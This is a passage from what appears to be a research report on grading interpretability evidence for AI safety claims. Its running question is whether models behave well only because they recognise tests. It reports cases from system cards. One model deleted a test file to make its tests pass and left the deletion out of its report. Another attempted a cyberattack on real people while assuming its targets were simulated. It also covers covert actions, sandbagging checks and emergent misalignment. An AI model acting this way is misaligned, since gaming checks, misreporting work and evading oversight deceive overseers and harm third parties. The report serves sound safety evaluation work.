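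Hu and colleagues then fixed their method and criteria and applied them to 20 maths questions and 62 health questions.

| Criterion | Required | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the calculated effect and the hint's influence | Positive | 0.434 (0.133 to 0.687) |
| Average effect of adding the internal difference | Positive | −0.0022 (−0.0121 to 0.0099) |
| Change in effect as the dose increases | Positive | −0.0022 (−0.0122 to 0.0099) |
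| Effect of subtracting half of it | Negative | −0.0008 (−0.0089 to 0.0047) |
| Advantage over a random direction | Positive | −0.0020 (−0.0125 to 0.0110) |

The finding met the association criterion, with a positive correlation in both subjects, but failed the causal criteria. A reader who saw only the first row would think the finding had replicated.

The two outcomes are compatible because a correlation depends on the order of the effects, not their average. Suppose the calculated effects for four questions are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the hint's influence follows the same order. The correlation is perfect, but the average effect is zero. Similarly, adding the internal difference raised the target's probability on 27 questions and lowered it on 55.

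The logic results agreed partly because they came from the same 25 questions. If the effect happened to be mostly positive for those questions, the average, the dose response and the reversal would all look right. The researchers could see this problem only when they tested new subjects with criteria they had already fixed.

After the failure, Hu and colleagues found that the calculated effect had the same sign as the measured one on 73 of the 82 questions, or 89%. They label this result post hoc and say that it doesn't change the outcome of the original test. Even always guessing "lower" would have been right on 55 questions, or 67%. The two effects also have to agree for a small enough change, because the calculated effect is the slope of the measured effect at a dose of zero. Their agreement shows that the model responds smoothly to this change, but it is hardly independent evidence about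 how hints influence answers.

The developer's team could have the same problem. Its ablation raised misconduct from 2% to 10% on average, but it may have made the model more careful in some tests and much less careful in others. If deployment involved a different mix of situations, the average effect there could be smaller or reversed. A correlation between the direction's activity and conduct would not reveal this.

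Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is a better example of what to do after a failed test. They looked for a way to correct Qwen's answers when rewording a multiple-choice question led it to a wrong one. Restoring part of the model's activity from the original wording had no clear benefit on average, but it did seem to help when the rewording had caused an error. They then wrote a new rule for those cases and, without changing it further, tested it on 250 new questions. The rule corrected 13 of 27 errors, while none of 108 random changes of the same size corrected any.

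To test whether the restored activity had simply pushed the model towards a particular letter, such as B, they rotated the answer options and borrowed activity from other questions with the same correct letter. The question's own activity corrected 16 of 37 errors. They tried four borrowed versions on each of the same errors, and only 10 of these 148 attempts succeeded. A push towards the right letter may explain some of the benefit, but apparently not most of it. The rotation also revealed a limit that the first test could not have shown. Of 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order of the options, 28 did so in only one order.

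## How safety assessments have combined internal evidence

AI developers have the same problem when they use internal evidence to judge a model before release. Anthropic does this in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. Several address the running example's question of whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

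Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* relies on three of the four kinds of evidence. The co-perturbation evidence comes from the later stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that evaluation-related features became active more often during these stages. Over the same period, the model misbehaved less in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong.

The researchers then suppressed some of these features, along with directions they had found by contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as fictional and one presenting it as real. In 50 scenarios run by an AI auditor, suppressing several of the directions made the model mention testing less and behave worse. The strongest effects were well outside the range produced by suppressing random features at the same strength. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train a system on user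 data marked "Do Not Use". When the researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy.

To test co-occurrence, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned testing too often for the analysis to work. Among responses that didn't mention testing, four features weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. This check was useful because steering alone can't show how much a direction normally affects behavior. However, all the prompts were honeypots, so the model's recognition of testing may have varied little between them, which would weaken the correlation even if the features mattered a great deal.

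Anthropic concluded that the model's good conduct was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It said it didn't understand the mechanism, and that the effect didn't require strategic deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The conclusion is carefully worded, and the main doubt is whether what the researchers suppressed should be called "evaluation awareness".

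The strongest rival explanation is reduced wariness. A model that is worse at noticing fake or suspicious content should be more likely to go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. The extra misconduct took this form, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. A more trusting model would also behave worse with real users who tried to deceive it, so its misconduct would not show that it had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested. Anthropic points out that its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and that the features don't seem to represent ethics, but wariness isn't an ethical concept, so it could still explain the results. The user-data example is some evidence against this explanation, because the model had noticed the rule it was breaking.

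Anthropic also raises the possibility that writing "this is a test" restrains the model, whatever it represents internally. Researchers could check this by preventing the model from writing such remarks while leaving the direction unchanged. They could test the wariness explanation by suppressing the same features when the model handles suspicious requests in ordinary use. If its conduct worsened as much as it did in tests, the features would probably represent wariness. This experiment would require realistic data, and *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers can't validate any measure of test recognition, including a probe, without data from deployment.

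The model might also be responding to what it thinks a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest differences between tests and production in the models that most often stated the wrong test objective. Random features can't distinguish between recognizing a test and having a belief about its purpose.

Anthropic also drew some reassurance from the suppression experiments, because the model still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. That reassurance depends on suppression having removed most of the recognition, since any that remained could still have been improving the model's behaviour. The warning needs less support, because it requires only that suppressing recognition made conduct worse.

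### Later assessments of the same question

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used directions that matched the claim more closely. Researchers wrote pairs of similar prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether someone was monitoring its output, or whether it behaved differently when observed. The control directions came from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls are good for measuring how any push of that size affects the model, but they don't involve wariness either, so they can't rule it out as an explanation.

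Suppressing the three directions modestly increased misconduct, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The researchers suppressed the directions about as strongly as they could without making the model produce strange output, and they ran the experiments on an early version of the model. Stronger suppression might have affected deception too, so the small effect is only weak evidence that test recognition doesn't matter for deception.

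Two methods gave conflicting results in another part of the Mythos Preview assessment. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and didn't mention the deletion in its report. A tool that translates activations into text described thoughts about grading at about 10% of the tokens, but a sparse autoencoder found no feature for a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the translations and suspected that the autoencoder was too small, which is plausible because autoencoders are known to miss features. But the model had been told in its prompt that most of its reward depended on passing the tests, so a representation of grading would be unsurprising. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether this representation affected the model's behavior.

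Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on a similar translation tool. An AI investigator searched transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, for places where the translated activations differed from what the model wrote. In some of these places, the model apparently recognised a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, it apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse a request, but complied anyway. Anthropic didn't consider these findings signs of significant misalignment. Its analysis of the model's internals didn't include suppression, so Anthropic couldn't determine whether recognising the tests had changed the model's behaviour.

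In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. An AI judge decided that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size of this effect or whether it made behaviour better or worse. The complaint seems fair, because a judge that connects an internal state to a choice is interpreting a co-occurrence, and could make the same connection if the state had no effect.

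The direction of the effect matters because recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's conduct. During a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Meta's Muse Spark called its test scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still took covert actions.

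The effect of test recognition also differs between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards or away from test recognition and found different effects on safety. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour, although tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations. The hypothetical developer therefore can't use an estimate from another company's model, and may not be able to use one from its own previous model.

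### Features linked to broad misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for an internal explanation by comparing a model's sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. They called the feature with the strongest influence on misalignment the "toxic persona".

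| Evidence | Finding | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-perturbation | The feature became more active in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data | All the data contained bad answers, so any feature associated with bad answers might become more active |
| Steering | Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better | The feature might affect the tone or content of the model's answers, even if fine-tuning caused misalignment by another route |
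| Labels from example texts | The texts that activated it most included many quotations from morally dubious characters | The most extreme examples may not be typical of what activates it |

The steering results support the word "control" in the paper's title, because researchers could use the feature to make misalignment more or less common. They give less support to the stronger claim that fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by activating a toxic persona. Steering in both directions doesn't strengthen that claim, because a wrong label for the feature would make both results misleading in the same way.

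The main rival explanation is that the feature represents harmful or objectionable text in general rather than a particular character. Researchers could compare texts in which an unpleasant character gives sound advice with texts in which a pleasant one gives harmful advice. A persona feature should respond more to the unpleasant character. They could also set the feature in a misaligned model to the value it has in the original model on the same prompt. If this restored nearly as much good behavior as replacing the whole activation at that layer, the feature would probably account for most of the change that fine-tuning made there.

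*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the approach to three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It turns candidate features up in aligned models and down in misaligned ones. Because these models and their autoencoders differ from OpenAI's, a result that held in all three could not be a quirk of that one model. But the study defines the best steering strength as the one that produces the most misalignment with at most 10% incoherent answers. This is reasonable for testing whether a feature can cause misalignment, but it will tend to overstate how much the feature contributes at its normal strength. Random features would be a fair comparison only if researchers tuned the strength of those features in the same way.

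A developer could monitor features like these for signs of trouble. If a toxic-persona feature became much more active after a round of training, that would be a good reason to investigate. If its activity stayed low, the developer would learn much less, because the model could be misaligned in a way that doesn't involve this feature.

### Why presence and absence need different evidence

A developer can establish that a dangerous tendency is present by finding one convincing case. To establish that there is no such tendency, it has to consider every situation the model might meet and every form the tendency might take. The two claims also depend on different error rates. Let p be the probability of a dangerous tendency before the assessment, s the chance that the assessment detects one if it exists, and f the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Then

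P(danger∣alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

P(danger∣no alarm) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The table applies these formulas to two hypothetical assessments, with p = 0.1.

| Assessment | Detects danger | False alarms | Risk after an alarm | Risk after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| Sensitive | 99% | 30% | 27% | 0.2% |

The strict assessment is much better than the sensitive one for showing that a danger exists, but much worse for ruling it out. Matched controls and random directions mostly reduce false alarms. Passing an assessment is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model is less likely to pass than a safe one, so ruling out a danger depends more on the detection rate, which developers seldom know. Exercises with planted objectives provide estimates of that rate, but it may be far lower for a model that recognises the exercise.

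Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging by having an AI grader read 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader never misses a case, finding none in 500 random transcripts implies with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. If it catches only half, the upper limit is about 1.2%, and if it catches none, the result sets no upper limit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, so the grader's miss rate may be considerable. Anthropic describes the check as lightweight. It generally found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the test results, which is a narrower conclusion than that the model never sandbags.

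Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim of absence, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each indicate that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment and an examination of how the current models were trained each indicate that it is somewhat unlikely.

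The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments could support alone, which is justified only if they are unlikely to all be wrong together. If each argument halved the odds of hidden misalignment and all four were independent, together they would reduce the odds to a sixteenth of their original value. But the argument from experience with earlier models partly depends on assessments that those models might also have recognised as tests. If that argument and the current assessment always failed together, the reduction would be only to an eighth. The examination of training should be less vulnerable, because a model can't affect it simply by behaving well in tests. The Risk Report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

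*Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a more cautious review. The reviewers rated the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because artificial honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them.

### The cost of each error

How much evidence a developer needs also depends on what its mistakes would cost. Let M be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and F the cost of holding back a safe one. If p is now the probability of danger given all the evidence, holding back has the lower expected cost when

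pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently M/F > (1 − p)/p.

Suppose, for simplicity, that releasing the hypothetical developer's model would be a mistake if the claim about its direction is true, and safe otherwise. At the starting confidence of 0.1, the developer should hold the model back if a mistaken release would be more than nine times as harmful as a needless delay. Four agreeing lines of evidence that might share a fault raised confidence to 0.21, which lowers that threshold to about 3.8. The claim is still probably false, but if a mistaken release would be five times as harmful as a needless delay, the developer should now hold the model back instead of releasing it.

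The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a few hundred benign training examples could restore good behaviour in a misaligned model, so a developer could reasonably do this on fairly weak evidence. Retraining the hypothetical model to ignore the direction would be much riskier, because if the direction represents high stakes, the retraining might make the model careless when mistakes matter most.

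False alarms also accumulate. If a developer runs ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. If any failure blocks a release, the developer will often delay safe models, and its staff may learn to ignore the checks. If it blocks a release only when all ten checks fail, it will miss any danger that even one check fails to detect.

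### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

Some researchers think that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, because people will be using the model in the meantime. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any failure in a test as an artefact of testing. Anthropic similarly raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after problems in cybersecurity evaluations, because it had become less certain.

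A developer that waits for clear evidence may find it harder to obtain if later models are more difficult to monitor. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The opposite view is that a developer that acts on weak evidence may act on the wrong explanation. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests, so a developer that assumed they did better would have made the wrong correction. Interpretations of new results can also change quickly. peralice described Claude Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid" in the title of a post about how the model responded to being told of a test, but later withdrew the description. If any worrying internal signal can stop a release, a company also has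 a reason not to look for such signals.

Whether the hypothetical developer should delay the release depends largely on how long the missing evidence would take to get. It could compare tests with ordinary requests of equal stakes in a few days, and should probably wait for the result, which could change both its decision and its choice of remedy. A complete account of how the model recognises tests might take years, so the developer will have to decide without it. In the meantime, it could release the model to a small group of users and monitor their conversations closely, which would also provide some of the deployment data that its tests lack.

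## A procedure for grading a safety-critical claim

The hypothetical developer has to write down how strong the evidence about the direction is, whether it releases its model or waits. Public health and medicine have rules for stating the strength of evidence, and two sets of these rules are useful templates.

### How cancer experts combine three kinds of evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judges whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer, under the rules in its *Preamble 2019* (2019). A working group grades human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately, then combines the grades. Human evidence is "sufficient" if studies show a positive association and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the group can't rule out all three. Animal evidence is usually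 sufficient if the agent causes cancer in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence is "strong" if several experimental systems give consistent results that fit together.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not necessary | Not necessary | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
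| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | Probably carcinogenic (2A) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Probably carcinogenic (2A) |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Probably carcinogenic (2A) |
| Limited or inadequate | Not necessary | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens | Probably carcinogenic (2A) |
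| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic (2B) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited, or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic (2B) |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Possibly carcinogenic (2B) |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Possibly carcinogenic (2B) |
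| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Not classifiable (3) |
| Any other combination | | | Not classifiable (3) |

An agent with limited evidence of all three kinds is "possibly carcinogenic". Limited human evidence alone would put it in the same category, so the other two kinds add nothing until one of them is sufficient or strong. If the evidence is independent, this rule is stricter than probability theory requires, since four weak results could raise the developer's confidence from 0.10 to 0.64. But experts seldom know that their evidence is independent, and the rule makes it harder to reach a strong verdict from weak studies.

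Two other IARC rules have close parallels in interpretability. Experts discount tumours in animals if there is strong evidence that the chemical causes them by a mechanism humans lack. Researchers should similarly discount a patching result that works by switching on a pathway the unaltered model doesn't use. IARC also tells experts to be cautious about oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, because harmless substances cause it too. Researchers should be equally cautious about a mechanism they can find as easily for false claims as for true ones.

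The working group must explain its reasoning and say which evidence was pivotal. It can depart from the table in exceptional cases if it gives clear reasons. The terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. Placing an agent in Group 3 does not mean the working group found it safe.

Interpretability researchers can't copy the table unchanged. IARC's three kinds of evidence usually have different biases. For example, the habits that confound a study of smokers don't affect laboratory rats. But a probe and an ablation that use the same prompts on the same model may share a bias.

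### How doctors raise and lower their certainty

More than 100 organisations endorse GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They start at high for randomised trials and at low for observational studies, then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five reasons. The last column of the table is an analogy.

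| Reason to lower certainty | In medicine | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Test prompts that also have higher stakes |
| Imprecision | The best decision differs between the two ends of the confidence interval | Too few runs to distinguish 3% misconduct from 10% |
| Inconsistency | Results differ and nobody can explain why | A probe and an ablation point to different layers |
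| Indirectness | The studies used other patients, other treatments or a surrogate outcome | Conduct in tests stands in for conduct in deployment |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies are missing | The team tried other layers and didn't report them |

Reviewers can also raise a rating. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering a raise of one level when observational studies find a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels when it is above 5 or below 0.2. The studies must be sound, and precise enough to exclude less extreme values.

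These thresholds do fairly well on the medical cases described earlier. The ninefold risk for smokers would justify raising the evidence from low to high. The evidence that hormone therapy halved the risk of heart disease would stay low because the interval extended to 0.56. The vitamin C evidence would also stay low. However, this isn't an independent test of GRADE, because its developers already knew about cases like these.

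A steady dose-response relationship can also raise certainty, but Guyatt and colleagues warn that it can come from a confounder. Heavier smokers drank more coffee, for example, so several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, even though smoking was the cause. In the same way, suppressing the developer's direction more strongly might steadily increase misconduct even if the direction represents stakes.

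GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook*, parts of which newer guidance has replaced, sensibly tells reviewers not to average good and bad studies. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of steroids for pneumonia in which treatment shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days in the weaker trials and 1.0 day in the better ones. The reviewers used only the better trials.

GRADE's starting points are less suitable for interpretability. If ablation started at high and probing at low, the developer's ablation would get a good grade even though the main doubt is about what the direction represents. Running the same ablation more carefully wouldn't remove that doubt.

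### Proposals for auditing interpretability

Lan and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) propose a public auditing platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a study at any time. The community would turn good practice into guidelines, and software would track what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim that depends on it would get a warning. This record would also make it easier to notice when two lines of evidence depend on the same prompts.

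One example is an audit of research on a hypothetical medical model that flags possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers have used activation patching to identify the components responsible. The auditors find that the prompts are realistic, the baselines are sound and the main results reproduce, but that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they measure the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, so the central claim fails.

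This study would have passed a checklist that covered everything except the measure. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and they want guidelines to be "Guides, not Doctrines". They also say that people should try and refine an auditing system before anyone adopts or trusts it.

Lan and colleagues wrote that the field had no widely accepted and consistently enforced standard. Lin and Liu have asked the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add their disclosure norm to submission checklists, with an exemption for papers that avoid causal language. That exemption is reasonable for a conference but would be a loophole for a developer, which could delete the word "causes" from a report and still act as if the direction caused good behaviour.

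A review of a real safety argument comes closer to what the developer needs. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses each body of evidence by whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. The results on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, moderately supported the claim that current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that they lack the situational awareness that would matter in deployment. Evidence should be graded separately for each claim it is used to support, as it was here.

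### The procedure

The procedure below combines these models with the arguments and cases from earlier sections. It is this report's own procedure, not a published standard.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, at the strength the decision requires.
2. Write down the rival explanations, and ask someone outside the team to add more.
3. List each line of evidence with its main bias and the direction of that bias.
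4. Group the lines that a single fault could explain, and count each group once.
5. Choose a test that the claim should pass and the likeliest rival should fail.
6. Before running it, record what each explanation predicts and what would count as failure.
7. Repeat the main experiments with other defensible settings, and report how often the conclusion holds.
8. Report every test, including the failures.
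9. Grade the claim.
10. Base the decision on the lowest grade among the claims it depends on.

Step 1 comes first because researchers easily overstate results. Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims they examined were overstated. The sentence should describe what the developer will rely on, regardless of the verbs used in the developer's report.

Some evidence suggests that writing down rival explanations helps. Lin and Liu found, on their stricter count, that two of seven activation-patching papers treated a validation score as causal support, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction. They think well-known work on patching illusions made patching researchers more careful. The samples are small and the counts come from abstracts, but it makes sense that people watch for an error once someone has named it.

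The earlier table of biases is a starting point for steps 3 and 4. If the team can't tell whether two lines of evidence share a bias, it should put them in one group. It should also test for a suspected fault even when all its results agree. Heart attack results from trials of the painkiller rofecoxib showed no measurable disagreement beyond chance, but GRADEpro reports that the relative risk was 3.88 in trials where an outside committee judged the outcomes and 0.79 in the others.

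In step 7, a team should vary several settings, because it can't easily guess which ones matter. In Mahale's study, the type of ablation and the corrupted prompts together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size. Yet fixing the type of ablation reduced disagreement between the final statements only from 73.2% to 70.1%, and fixing the random seed reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points. A team that varied only the seed would have thought its conclusion much more stable than it was. Mahale also recommends using published, fixed code to turn results into statements, so that nobody can adjust the wording to suit each result.

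Step 8 matters because selective reporting can hide many unfavorable results. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which considered 38 of them positive. Researchers published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, they published 11 as positive and only three as not positive. As a result, about 94% of the published trials looked positive, although the FDA considered only 51% of all the registered trials positive.

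The grades for step 9 follow IARC in asking whether the experts can rule out other explanations.

| Grade | Condition | Usually enough to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least two groups with different main biases each contain a result that the likeliest rival failed to predict. The conclusion holds across most defensible settings, and the methods have done well on cases with known answers | Relying on the claim for a decision that is hard to reverse |
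| Moderate | One group contains such a result, and the team fixed its prediction beforehand | A longer delay, or a remedy that does little harm if the claim is false |
| Limited | The results fit the claim, but a listed rival explains them all | Further tests, monitoring, a short delay or a restricted release |
| Inadequate | The results don't bear on a claim this strong, or they conflict and nobody can explain why | Nothing that depends on the claim being true or false |
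| Evidence against | The claim failed a test that a true claim would probably have passed | Setting the claim aside, while testing its rivals |

Unlike the validity tiers described earlier, these grades don't rise just because several methods agree. The most likely rival explanation must also have predicted a different result. The last column is only a guide, since the right threshold also depends on how much harm each type of error would do. If a catastrophe is possible, even limited evidence could justify a long delay.

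### What common combinations of evidence support

The table applies the grades to a role claim such as "this direction carries recognition of tests and so improves conduct".

| Evidence | What the team can say | Grade for the role claim |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence and plausibility only | "The signal predicts the concept on prompts like these, and we can see how the model might use it" | Inadequate |
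| The same, with co-perturbation | "The signal and the behaviour change together when we change the prompts" | Limited |
| Ablation without matched controls | "Altering the model here changes the behaviour" | Limited |
| Ablation with matched controls | "This component matters more than comparable ones" | Limited, or moderate if the control keeps the likeliest rival's feature and removes only the one in the claim |
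| All four kinds agree but share a bias | What the best single line supports | Limited |
| The lines disagree | "These results conflict", with any explanation the team has tested | Inadequate, unless a sound line outweighs a poor one |

The control for an ablation has to address the right rival, and a random direction can't separate tests from stakes.

When the correlational and interventional evidence disagree, the team should ask which is more likely to be wrong. A crude ablation that finds no effect shouldn't override a careful correlational comparison. If neither is clearly more reliable, the team can check whether one of the rival explanations predicted the disagreement and, if so, test that explanation first.

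### Grading the running example

The team's main decision is whether to treat the 10% misconduct rate under ablation as a forecast for deployment. This depends on several claims, so the team should grade each one.

The most likely rival explanation is still that the direction represents high stakes. This would explain all four lines of evidence, so they go into one group. Other possibilities are that the direction represents wariness of fake or suspicious content, or that ablation creates abnormal activations.

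| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The direction distinguishes tests from ordinary requests | Moderate, if the probe also passes a planned check on new prompts | Overfitting would not predict success on new prompts, but this is only one kind of evidence |
| Conduct in tests depends on this direction in particular | Limited | The team hasn't ablated any control directions |
| The direction carries recognition of tests and so improves conduct | Limited | High stakes would explain every result |
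| Misconduct in deployment will be about 10% | Inadequate | It depends on the previous claim, and there are no deployment data |

The fivefold increase in misconduct is not a good reason to raise the grade. GRADE's rule for large effects relies on modelling of how much confounders can distort observational studies. Nobody has done similar work for ablation, where an abnormal activation might cause a change of almost any size.

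The team could report its conclusion like this:

> Removing this direction raised misconduct in our tests from 2% to 10% of runs. We have limited evidence that the direction represents the model's recognition that it is being tested. It could instead represent high stakes, which would explain all four of our results, so we count them as one group of evidence. We have inadequate evidence about the rate of misconduct in deployment, so neither percentage should be used to estimate it. Matched prompts can separate test recognition from high stakes. If the results support test recognition, we will raise the claim's grade to moderate.

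Under the illustrative figures in the earlier section on agreement, the team's confidence in the role claim is now 0.21. A fifth positive result from the same prompts would not raise it. Running the probe on prompts with equal stakes would be more useful, since a positive result would raise confidence to 0.35 and a negative one would lower it to 0.08. But even a positive result would leave the grade at "limited", because the direction might encode both test recognition and stakes, and the model might be using only the stakes to decide how to behave.

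The patching experiment with matched pairs, described in the section on ablation, would change the grade most, because it tests both what information the direction carries and whether that information affects behaviour.

Suppose a true claim would pass this test 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Passing would raise confidence in the claim from 0.21 to 0.68 and its grade from limited to moderate. Failing would lower confidence to 0.06, and the grade would become "evidence against" if patching the whole activation did change behavior. The claim has only about a 25% chance of passing, so it makes sense to run the experiment before retraining the model.

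The nearest alternative is to ablate the direction on high-stakes requests from real users. This would test whether the ablation makes the model careless in general. But if the model stayed careful, the result would be harder to interpret, because real requests might give it other reasons for caution.

Even if the claim passed, wariness would remain a rival explanation, because prompts that look like tests may also look fake. To reach a strong grade, the team could suppress the direction while the model handles suspicious requests in ordinary use, and check that the model's behavior hardly changes. The team would also need to try its methods on models for which the correct answer is already known. Even then, the forecast for deployment would remain inadequate until the developer had some data from actual use.

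### Costs, abuses and missing tests

The procedure takes time and compute. If the team tried four layers, three substituted values, three sets of prompts and two definitions of misconduct, it would have to run 72 versions of its ablation. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 150 paired runs per version for a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10%, or 10,800 runs in all. The more cautious guarantee described earlier, which holds however much the results vary, would require about 1,150 per version. The team could use fewer runs for most versions, but people would still have to write and check the matched prompts.

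The procedure will also give low grades to some true claims. Avery's six kinds of evidence about DNA all depended on the same purified material, so his claim would have been graded "limited" although it was basically correct. That could be dangerous when the claim is a warning. A developer that wanted to release its model could point to the word "limited" and do nothing, so the grade has to come with a list of actions it already justifies.

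A team could game the other steps too. It might list only weak rivals, choose a control that any result would beat, or divide one group of evidence into two. Under Mahale's protocol, the company making the claim chooses which settings count as defensible. It must provide a citation for each one, which helps, but it could still leave out inconvenient settings. The best safeguard is probably to let someone who doesn't benefit from the release choose the main rival and its test, and to give that person the full record of experiments.

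Careful people will still disagree. BMJ Best Practice says that two people can reasonably reach different GRADE ratings from the same evidence. Guyatt and colleagues note that studies have found poor agreement between users of RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials. They also describe reviews that set the threshold for calling a study high-risk at one, two or three flaws, and say there is no definitive way to choose it.

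Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, so we don't know whether claims with higher grades are true more often. Researchers could find out by giving teams evidence about models with planted behaviours and asking them to grade a mixture of true and false claims. If 60% of the claims graded limited and 80% of those graded moderate were true, the test would need about 80 claims at each grade to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Two teams should also grade each claim separately, because a grade is of little use to a developer if it depends mainly on who assigned it.
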